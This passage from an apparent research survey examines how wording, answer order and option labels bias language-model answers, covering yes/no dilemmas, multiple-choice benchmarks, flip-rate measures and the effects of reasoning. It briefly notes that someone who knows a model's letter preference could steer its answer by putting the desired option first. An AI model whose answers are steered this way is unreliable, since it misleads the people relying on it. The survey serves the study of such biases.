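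The lean also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang repeated the tests for three configurations, changing the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". With letters, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the 95% interval around the new value included zero. With numbers, it fell from +0.38 to +0.07. With "yes" and "no" answers, Luna's word term went from −0.03 to −0.29, so the model had seemed to favor neither word but now leaned clearly toward "no".

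The other two configurations, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, leaned toward "no" under both kinds of reversal. In Sonnet 4.5, the word term strengthened from −0.70 to −0.85 and the position term weakened from −0.21 to −0.11. In Haiku 4.5, the overall pull with "yes" first strengthened from −0.74 to −0.94. Their pull toward "no" does not depend on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment may well depend on those verbs, so its +0.42 is better treated as a result for that wording than as a general trait of the model.

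No simple rule predicts which bias a model will have. Both Gemini configurations leaned slightly toward the first option in yes/no questions, while every sizeable position effect in a Claude model favoured the last option. With different labels, the same model could lean the opposite way. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones. All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero, but with so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance. Under a stricter test that corrects for this and ignores very small effects, 20 of the 23 still had at least one effect.

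### Why a decided model can look unbiased

The averages above also depend on the choice of dilemmas. A small pull toward "no" may change a model's answer when it has almost no preference between the two courses, but rarely will when its preference is strong. A model could therefore pass a bias test simply because its makers, or the testers, chose questions on which it had strong preferences.

To allow for this, Huang measured each model's stance without a two-way choice. The models rated how acceptable each course was, using 24 combinations of numerical scale and wording. Huang converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for the rule-following course from the average for the cost-benefit course. The result, θ, runs from −1 to +1, and a value near zero means the model rated the two courses about equally. Changing the form of the rating question moved these scores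 much less than the strongest pulls moved the yes/no answers, so Huang used the scores as a reference.

Huang then fitted the yes/no answers with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter m is how far the answer format shifts the model's apparent stance, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course of action to accepting it. When s is small, the model switches abruptly as soon as θ passes the tie.

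The next table shows the difference b = p₊ − p₋ that the formula gives for two values of s when m = −0.10, a moderate pull toward "no".

| Stance θ | Pull b when s = 0.20 | Pull b when s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.24 | −0.76 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The shift m is the same in every cell. On an evenly balanced dilemma, it changes the gradual model's answers by 24 percentage points and the abrupt model's by 76. On a dilemma with θ = 0.4, it has no visible effect on the abrupt model's answers. A test made up only of such dilemmas would miss the bias, even though it could badly distort the same model's answers on a close case.

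Three configurations in the study had almost no average pull, and the fit suggests a different reason for each. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull toward either word could easily have shown up in its answers. The estimate of m for the word effect was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one, and it is not evidence about the lean toward the affirmative that the same model showed with letters.

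Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests a fairly strong pull toward "no" and a weaker one toward the first option, though the model's firm opinions mostly hid both. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting switched answers so abruptly (s = 0.03) that 18 dilemmas were too few to estimate its susceptibility precisely.

Huang tested the formula by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before reading the yes/no answers. The average effects were close to the predictions. The word effect was −0.49, against a predicted −0.44, and the position effect was −0.32, against a predicted −0.37. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position. Reusing the average position effect from the original dilemmas would have given a better forecast than the formula did. The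 evidence is stronger for the general pattern, in which the pull is largest near a tie, than for the exact curve.

### What reasoning changes

Users can ask newer models to reason more or less before answering, but the models sometimes don't reason at all. At their low-effort settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on the main yes/no questions, and Luna wrote none on 89% of them. Even at high effort, Luna skipped reasoning on 62% of these questions. Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 8,000 tokens, typically used seven tokens. Someone who compared answers only by setting could therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning had no effect, when the model had not reasoned.

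The table below compares each model without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting Huang used for it. Token counts are medians over all requests, and the pull is measured with "yes" first.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Yes/no pull, without → with | Verdict attachment with letters, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 639 | −0.74 → −0.42 | +0.03 → −0.06 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 476 | −0.91 → −0.22 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
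| Sonnet 4.6 | 656 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Opus 5 | 191 | −0.32 → −0.04 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 229 | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 65 | −0.08 → −0.09 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the pull in Sonnet 4.5 and nearly removed it in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, it moved the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word term at about −0.15. With reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini became more inclined to say "yes", with a pull of +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's yes/no pull barely changed, but its verdict attachment fell by almost half, so a test that used only "yes" and "no" would not have shown the improvement.

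A smaller average pull can also mean that the model has become more decided. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced m by 59%, from −0.42 to −0.17, but s fell by about as much, from 0.38 to 0.14. For a perfectly balanced dilemma, the formula depends only on the ratio of m to s, which hardly changed, so it gives a pull of about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. On this reading, reasoning left fewer dilemmas close enough to a tie for the word "no" to matter, but did little to reduce the word's effect on those that remained. The estimate with reasoning is rather uncertain, since more than half of the fitted probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

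### How far the results reach

The study is less precise than its large number of requests makes it look. Repeating a question thousands of times gives a good estimate of how a model answers that question, but the conclusions rest on at most 18 dilemmas, many of which models may have seen in training. The study also has only one author, so an independent replication would be useful, especially for the result about verdict attachment.

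Some of the largest figures are based on even less evidence. Huang's comparison needs a readable answer to all four versions of a question, but Sonnet 4.5 often failed to give a clear "yes" or "no", so only 43% of its planned sets were complete. Its results with the letters A and B come from only 11 dilemmas. If the model was more likely to avoid a plain answer when it was unsure, the remaining answers may distort the estimate of the pull.

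The model behind a name can also change. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order bias fell by about half, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Another measure, the effect of reversing the question, did not change. Huang collected Sonnet 4.6's answers at the highest reasoning setting about two weeks after the others, so part of the drop in its position effect across reasoning settings may be due to the later date.

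Huang treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but someone who is undecided could reasonably answer "no" to both questions without any bias toward the word "no". Huang offers some evidence against neutrality as the explanation. When the models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to one course. Sonnet 4.5's excess of "no" answers also disappeared when letters stood for "yes" and "no", whereas a neutral model should still have chosen the letter for "no". Neutrality is therefore unlikely to explain most of that model's lean, though it could still account for some answers from other models.

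Factual questions often avoid this difficulty. If every inspected bridge either passed or failed, then "Did this bridge pass?" and "Did this bridge fail?" have opposite correct answers, and no neutral position makes "no" right for both. An uncertain model might still say "no" to both, but one of those answers would be wrong. Huang's method of varying the question, the order and the labels would work for such questions with little change. It would also separate the effect of the answer word from the effect of its position in a study like Braun's.

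Bias may also increase with doubt on factual questions, although Huang did not test this. A model that is sure of an answer should give it regardless of which word expresses it, but when a model is nearly undecided, the word or its position may determine the answer. If so, a test made up mostly of easy questions would underestimate how much wording affects a model.

The sizes and directions of the pulls are much less likely to carry over. Sonnet 4.5's word effect of −0.70 comes from a set of dilemmas that were all fairly close calls for that model, and in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests the direction of the lean could change with the set of questions. Luna's verdict attachment is an even weaker basis for prediction, because it shrank on the same dilemmas when Huang reversed the questions in a different way. People would probably consult an oracle mostly about questions that are hard to settle,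 and this account predicts the largest effects on those questions.

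## How much do the order and the labels of options change a multiple-choice answer?

Huang's questions allowed only yes or no, but a low-bandwidth oracle could choose from a longer list of answers. Most of what researchers know about longer lists comes from the multiple-choice exams they use to score language models. Each exam question has a known correct answer, so researchers can reorder the options and check whether the score changes.

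### The gap between the best and worst orders

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested how reordering the options affected the answers of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. On one question, GPT-4 changed its answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when they rearranged three of the five options.

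To find out how much order could matter, the researchers used the correct answers to put each question's options in the order that hurt the model most, and then in the order that helped it most. The table shows the accuracy in each case, calculated from their figures.

| Test | Options | GPT-4, worst to best | Gap | InstructGPT, worst to best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 5 | 71.7% to 94.6% | 22.9 | 48.3% to 91.4% | 43.1 |
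| Logical deduction | 3 | 84.2% to 97.3% | 13.1 | 24.6% to 98.7% | 74.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 27.0% to 80.0% | 53.0 | 2.0% to 72.0% | 70.0 |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 48.3% to 90.1% | 41.8 | 16.3% to 82.8% | 66.5 |
| Professional law | 4 | 53.4% to 78.2% | 24.8 | 23.7% to 74.3% | 50.6 |

The paper summarises these gaps as roughly 13% to 75%. The largest gap is InstructGPT's, and it is the difference between the model's accuracy under its best and worst option orders, not an improvement on the usual order. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) incorrectly cites the range as showing that shuffling can raise GPT-4's accuracy by up to 75%.

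The gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A single random shuffle would change the score much less, because some questions would get a helpful order and others a harmful one. A large gap doesn't prove that a model prefers any position. A model that always chose A would score 0% with the worst orders and 100% with the best, but a model that guessed at random each time would come close to the same result if there were enough orders.

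Showing GPT-4 five worked examples before each question helped only a little. The gap shrank on three of the tests and grew slightly on the other two.

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

A month later, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presented a test that does reveal a preference. The test moved the correct answer to the same letter on every question and compared the scores. The table shows six of the 20 models studied on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

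| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

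A model unaffected by option letters and positions would score the same in each of the last four columns. Llama-30B scored 27 points higher with every answer at A than with every answer at D. Answer placement also changed its ranking against GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 14 points behind in the original order to 3 points ahead when every answer was at A for both models.

Some models choose certain option letters more often than others. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%.

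Shortening the list of options does not eliminate these biases. Zheng and colleagues also found preferences on questions with two or three options, and *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* reports that models remain vulnerable to reordering even after researchers delete several wrong options. Cutting an oracle's list from four answers to two would halve the bits it can send, but its choice could still depend on the order.

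### Separating the letter from the place

These experiments moved letters and positions together, so separating label bias from position bias requires lists with the letters out of their usual order.

With two options, separating the effects of position and label takes two layouts, one with A at the top and one with B at the top. In each layout, each option's content must appear equally often at the top and the bottom so that any preference for the content cancels out. Suppose a model chooses the top option 70% of the time when its label is A but only 40% of the time when its label is B. An unbiased model would choose it 50% of the time in both layouts. The top option averages 55%, so position adds 5 points. The model chooses the option labeled A 70% of the time in the first layout and 60% in the second, an average of 65%, so the label adds 15 points. In the ordinary layout, with A at the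 top, the two effects add up to 20 points, and a researcher who used only that layout couldn't tell how much came from each.

To separate bias toward a letter from bias toward a position, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters labeling the options, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Shuffling spreads any position bias evenly across the four letters but leaves any letter bias in place. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was labeled A, B, C or D, and measured bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the letters in their usual order and 5.1 with the letters shuffled. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option.

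Both results suggest that this model's bias came mostly from the labels. The bias also appeared when the labels were lower-case letters or numbers instead of capital letters, with figures of 6.8 and 3.8 respectively.

Results for the other models were less consistent. On average across all 20 models, removing the letters cut the measured bias on MMLU roughly in half, from about 12.4 to 6.0. For Llama-30B it fell only from 8.5 to 7.0. For Llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the model's label and position biases had been offsetting each other.

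Zheng and colleagues conclude that labels are one primary cause of the bias and that position bias is weaker and less regular. The evidence is convincing for GPT-3.5-Turbo but weaker for the open models, because removing the letters also changed how the researchers determined a model's answer. They took the most probable letter when the options had letters, and otherwise compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in bias may come from that change.

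Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the option letters removed, with the options shuffled, and with both changes at once. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's choices were from an even spread over the options. A divergence of zero means the spread is even.

| Condition | Distance from an even spread | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
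| Letters shown, original order | 0.0191 | 67.6% |
| Letters removed, original order | 0.0101 | 67.1% |
| Letters shown, options shuffled | 0.0033 | 64.6% |
| Letters removed, options shuffled | 0.0018 | 23.8% |

The last accuracy figure is about what random guessing would achieve. Jeong and colleagues take it as evidence that the model had been relying on letters and order as shortcuts. This explanation is hard to accept because removing the letters alone lowered accuracy by half a point, and shuffling alone lowered it by three. Neither change removes the question or the text of the options, so it is unclear why the two together would reduce accuracy to about chance. An error in matching the model's written answers to the shuffled options would produce the same figure.

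The third row is also hard to interpret. If A stayed at the top while the contents moved, a bias toward A should have remained after the shuffling. Much of the original unevenness may have come from the positions of the correct answers in the benchmark.

Their other test of Claude 3 Haiku is easier to interpret. When they placed the correct answers only in positions that the model rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Placement therefore had a large effect, but this test, like the previous one, doesn't show whether the letter or the position caused it.

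### No position that every model prefers

The studies differ on which position makes an option more likely to be chosen. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that, on five-option questions, the best way to make GPT-4 choose one of its two leading candidates was to put that candidate first and the other last. The reverse order worked best for InstructGPT.

Zheng and colleagues found that even models from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different options. A single model's bias was fairly similar across subjects, but adding worked examples could change it. Llama-30B avoided C when given only the question and favoured C after five examples.

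Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, changed the positions of the correct answers in 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. Some of the models they tested were biased against D. They contrast this with an earlier finding that models are biased toward A, but the two findings are compatible, since five of the six models in the table above also lost accuracy when every correct answer was at D. They acknowledge that their test cannot show whether the bias is against the letter D or the last position.

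The order of the wrong options matters too. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which the correct answer was always D and the researchers swapped only the first two options. They found that the swap could change the models' answers by a statistically significant amount, with a larger effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo than on GPT-4.

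Jeong and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku picked the wrong option closest in meaning to the correct answer at a rate of 43.6% when that option was next to the correct answer and 33.4% when it was further away. These are presumably shares of the model's mistakes, because it answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Accuracy barely changed, so the order affected which wrong option the model picked more than how often it was wrong.

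### Counting the answers that change

A bias score like the one Zheng and colleagues used combines how many answers depend on the order of the options with how strongly those answers favour certain letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a way to separate these two factors exactly. It tests 41 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question.

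Each question was asked once for every rotation of its options, so every option appeared once in every position. A four-option question appeared as ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, where each letter stands for the text that originally had that label. The printed labels always ran A, B, C, D from the top. The letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so its answer changed from "heat" to "electrical", then "solar", then "light". The content still had some effect, because "heat" received between 32% and 44% of the probability when it was not at A, but the option at A received more each time.

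The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes between rotations. The radiator question counts as a flip even though the model gave the same letter every time. Testing only the rotations can miss questions whose answers would change under another order, since the rotations cover four of the 24 possible orders of four options. A measure that compares only two orders, such as the one in *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), can miss more.

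The positional skew is calculated from all the answers to the questions that flipped. It is the standard deviation of the shares of those answers that fell on each letter, so it is zero if the answers are spread evenly and grows as they concentrate on particular letters.

Ok and colleagues relate these two measures to a third, the pooled standard deviation, which is calculated from the letter shares over all answers, including those to questions that did not flip.

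Only questions whose answer changes when the options are rotated can make the overall shares of A, B, C and D uneven. Suppose a model chooses "heat" in all four rotations of a question. "Heat" appears once at each letter, so the model answers A, B, C and D once each. Every question with a stable answer adds the same even spread, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Let K be the number of options, F the flip rate, and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on that letter is then

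f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's departure from an even share is thus F times its departure among the flipping questions. The standard deviation is built from these departures, so it shrinks by the same factor:

pooled standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew.

Two invented models with four options show how much the combined figure can hide.

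| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Positional skew | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 0.31, 0.25, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.315, 0.228, 0.228, 0.228 |

For Model 1, the departures from 0.25 in the second row are 0.15, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. The average of their squares is 0.00875, whose square root is 0.094, and 0.40 × 0.094 is 0.037. Model 2 has a skew four times as large but a flip rate a quarter as large, so its pooled figure is almost the same.

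Model 1 is worse for someone who asks a single question once, because there is a 40% chance that the order of the options affects its answer, compared with 10% for Model 2. With Model 2, the letter of the answer is also a better guide to whether the order matters. If the questioner picks a rotation of the options at random and Model 2 answers A, the chance that the answer depends on the order is 0.09 / 0.315, or about 29%. If it answers with any other letter, the chance is about 1.5%. For Model 1, the chance is 52% after an A. It is lowest after a D, at 29%, which is about the same as for Model 2 after an A.

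When reordering the options changes Model 2's answer, the model nearly always chooses whichever option is at A. Someone who knew this and wrote the list could usually get the answer they wanted on those questions by putting it first.

Real models show the same contrast. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a four-option logic test, had nearly the same pooled standard deviation, but it came from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

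A high score also limits how many questions can flip, but only loosely. The model must answer a flipped question wrong in at least one rotation, so with K options the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate averaged over the rotations. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions could still flip on 20% of them, if it answered each of those wrong in just one of the four rotations.

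### How far the score moves

The flip rate counts changed answers even when the score stays the same. Ok and colleagues measure the effect on accuracy with the placement range, which is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when every correct answer is placed at A, then at B, and so on. In the table from Zheng and colleagues, the same calculation gives 27 points for Llama-30B, 13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7 for Llama-2-70B.

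On benchmarks with at least three options, the average placement range was 16.7 percentage points before any correction. The largest gaps that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported are far wider because they chose the best or worst order separately for each question. The placement range is measured with every correct answer at the same letter, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

The placement range can also be written in terms of the flip rate. Let S be the share of questions that a model gets right in every rotation, and let h(r) be its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct answer is at letter r. Its overall accuracy with the correct answers at r is S + F × h(r). S is the same for every letter, so

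placement range = F × (highest h − lowest h).

The range can therefore never exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. If the correct answers to the flipping questions were unrelated to the model's preferences, we would expect h to match g. The invented Model 1 would then have a placement range of 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.15), or 10 points, and Model 2 would have a range of 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.033), or about 9 points. The two models are also similar by this measure, although Model 1 changes its answer on four times as many questions. Some changes don't affect accuracy, because a model may switch from one wrong option to another.

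Order also affects comparisons between models. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that shuffling the options lowered every tested model's accuracy, but by different amounts. Ok and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same benchmark and found that rotating the options changed which model scored higher in 15.4% of the pairs.

Their design cannot separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, because each rotation changes both. A skew toward A could therefore come from either. Most of the results also use the first-token readout, and a model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

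Unlike a placement range, a flip rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so people could measure how often an oracle's answers depend on order even on questions that nobody else can answer. A low flip rate would not show that the answers were right, because a model that chooses the same wrong option in every rotation never flips.

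## Why does order matter, and do stronger models escape it?

Option order can change a model's answer only if the model is biased toward a letter or position and otherwise rates the options closely enough for that bias to decide the answer. Researchers have proposed several causes of the bias.

### Where the pull comes from

The simplest proposal is that a model favours some letters before the content of the options comes into play. Zheng and colleagues, who traced most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias to the labels, call this starting preference a prior and devised a way to estimate it. They assume that the probability of answering with letter r is proportional to

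prior(r) × content(option at r),

where the second factor measures how well the option at that letter fits the question. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an experimenter asks the question in every rotation and averages the logarithms for each letter, every option has stood at every letter once, so the content adds the same amount to all of them. Any difference that remains between the letters is the prior.

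Ok and colleagues estimated the prior this way on 5% of the questions in each benchmark and compared it with the answers to the rest. The answers that changed with option order leaned toward the letters the prior favoured. On four-option tests, the typical similarity between the prior and the pattern of these answers was 0.87, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. It fell to about −0.10 when the researchers scrambled which letter had which prior.

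To test the cause, they also divided the prior out of the models' probabilities. This lowered the positional skew by about 36% on average, while dividing by a scrambled prior raised it by about 34%. The letter preference therefore helps determine which letters the changing answers move to. But removing it lowered the flip rate by only about 2%, so a general preference for certain letters doesn't explain why so many answers change.

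A second proposed explanation is causal attention, which most language models use. The model's internal representation of each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes option A without any information about B, C and D, while its representation of D can already reflect a comparison with the other three. All the options are available by the time the model answers, but its representations of the earlier ones still contain no information about the later ones.

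*Lost in the Prompt Order*, another 2026 paper, shares two authors with the flip-rate study and examines the limits of causal attention. In line with that paper, Ok and colleagues put any reading passage before the question and the options, so that the model can use the passage when it processes the options. Causal attention explains why the design of these models doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order. It doesn't predict which position a model will favour, and models that all read from left to right favour different positions.

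Other researchers have looked for the preference inside the network. *UniBias* (2024), one of the studies that Ok and colleagues review, alters attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Choi and colleagues (2025) remove individual nodes linked to the bias. They also found that patterns of internal activity associated with the bias could be transferred from one dataset to another, and that choices were more uneven among wrong answers. If changing a component reduces the preference, that component contributes to it, but this doesn't explain how the model acquired the preference.

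Some of this bias may be accidental. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, took two very small Qwen3 models and stored their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, less precisely. They measured how unevenly the answers fell on the four letters, from 0 for an even spread to 0.75 for a model that always gives the same letter. Cutting the smaller model's weights from 16 bits to 4 raised this figure from 0.15 to 0.53. Adding random noise of the same size as that change instead left it at 0.15 in one trial and raised it to 0.37 in another.

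Random noise contains no information about letters, so a preference for one letter can apparently arise without a matching pattern in the training text. Which questions were sensitive to order also depended on the particular damage, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the two noisy copies of the smaller model. These models are small, though, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the damage that produced the strongest preferences also greatly reduced their accuracy.

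The prompt can also make a model favor certain letters. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answers. Adding five worked examples to the prompt widened the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers suspect that the gap widened because the examples' correct answers were unevenly spread over the letters. GPT-5.2 was hardly affected, with a gap of 3.6 points before the examples were added and 2.2 after.

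### Close questions change most

Zheng and colleagues' formula also shows why a bias toward a letter changes some answers but not others. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.32 for A and 0.20 for D, a ratio of 1.6, and only two options, X and Y, have a real chance of being chosen.

| Content favours X over Y by | X at A, Y at D | Y at A, X at D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | X wins by 6.4 to 1 | X wins by 2.5 to 1 |
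| 1.3 to 1 | X wins by 2.1 to 1 | Y wins by 1.2 to 1 |

The prior is the same in both rows, but it changes the answer only when the content favours X by less than 1.6 to 1. Huang found the same pattern in yes/no answers, where the bias was most visible near a tie.

Ok and colleagues tested this on their open-weight models by measuring the gap between a model's two most probable options in the ordinary order, then checking how well a small gap predicted that the answer would change under rotation. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer changed has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question whose answer stayed the same. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The median was 0.85, with 0.91 for the most accurate third of the results and 0.78 for the least accurate third.

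This could just reflect models being unsure when they are wrong, so the researchers looked only at questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. On some of these, the model switched from one wrong option to another, and on others it kept the same one. A small gap between options still distinguished the first group from the second, with a median AUC of 0.76, so how closely the options compete seems to matter in its own right.

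The same relation holds across all combinations of model and benchmark, where the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. Part of this correlation arises because accuracy limits how high the flip rate can be. But with four options, accuracy of 75% or below imposes no such limit, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88. It was −0.89 when the researchers measured accuracy and flip rate on different benchmarks. Positional skew had a much weaker correlation with accuracy, at −0.33, so a model can answer more questions correctly and still strongly favor certain positions on questions where its choice is close.

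Later training seems to have a similarly mixed effect. The further-trained models usually flipped less than their base versions, but in some pairs the remaining flips were more concentrated on particular letters.

These results don't prove that doubt causes the flips, as Ok and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody varied a model's doubt while holding everything else constant. The gap is also a weaker warning sign when the model's first answer is wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful. In those cases, it predicted disagreement among the answers in the other orders with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.84 when the first answer was right.

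### Asking the same question twice

The researchers always took the most probable letter from these open-weight models. They therefore assumed that asking the same question in the same order would give the same answer, so any change had to come from the order. Companies usually provide only written replies from closed models, and identical requests can produce different replies. An experimenter who changes the order and sees a new answer can't tell whether the order caused it without also repeating the original request.

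Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions from five subjects and requested one-letter replies. They used four rotations of the answer options and, as a control, repeated the questions in the original order.

| Model | Answer changed between two identical requests | Answer changed between two orders | Answer changed somewhere in four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
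| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

In the fair comparison, reordering changed Luna's answer 4.2 percentage points more often than repetition did. For the other two models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-6.1-Sol changed its answer on about nine questions either way. Without the second column, Luna would appear sensitive to order on a third of the questions, because the last column covers four requests, which have more chances to disagree than two.

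It would be a mistake to conclude that order influenced only 4.2% of Luna's answers. When answers are partly random, two orders can differ in their probabilities without producing many more disagreements than repetition does. Take a question with two plausible options, and let p and q be the probabilities of choosing the first of them in the two orders. Two identical requests disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other. One request in each order gives a disagreement with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

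extra disagreement = (p − q)².

If reordering lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.7, answers to identical requests differ 30% of the time on average, and answers to requests in different orders differ 34% of the time. A 20-point shift in probability therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement. Luna's result would fit a shift of about that size on every question, a complete reversal on about 4% of questions, or many mixtures of the two. The repeat control removes changes unrelated to order, but a small excess does not show that order has a small effect on every answer.

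A test that counts how often each letter is chosen is less affected by this kind of randomness, because random changes that favour no letter tend to cancel out. Ok and colleagues ran a cautious test of this sort on the same three models and found no clear bias toward any letter in any of them.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Li and colleagues tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and concluded that size and reasoning both reduce position bias. The table gives the placement ranges in percentage points. The third column shows results when the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering. The last column, also with step-by-step answers, gives the largest gap among Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

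| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Worst of four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

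There is better evidence that reasoning reduces order bias than that model size does. When models answered directly, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had almost twice the gap of the 8-billion one, and the largest DeepSeek model did worse than its predecessor. When they reasoned step by step, no model had a gap above 5.1 points in English, possibly because a model that has already written out its conclusion only has to find the matching letter.

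The paper goes further and describes models trained for long reasoning as nearly immune. Its multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models. The reasoning mode reduced the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, but V4 had little gap to reduce even without it.

The results in other languages are a reason not to rely on a single English result. A model may be less sure of its answers in a language it has seen less often, which could explain part of the difference. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.2, whose gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 6.0 in Arabic. Random variation between requests can hardly explain the Chinese gap either, because it would not favour one letter by so much over 1,425 questions.

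High scores can also make order effects nearly impossible to see. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the five answer choices had no meaningful effect on performance. GPT-5 got 98.8% right on the larger of two question sets, which had 1,037 questions. If it did equally well in both orders, at most 2.4% of its answers can have changed, because a changed answer must be wrong in at least one order.

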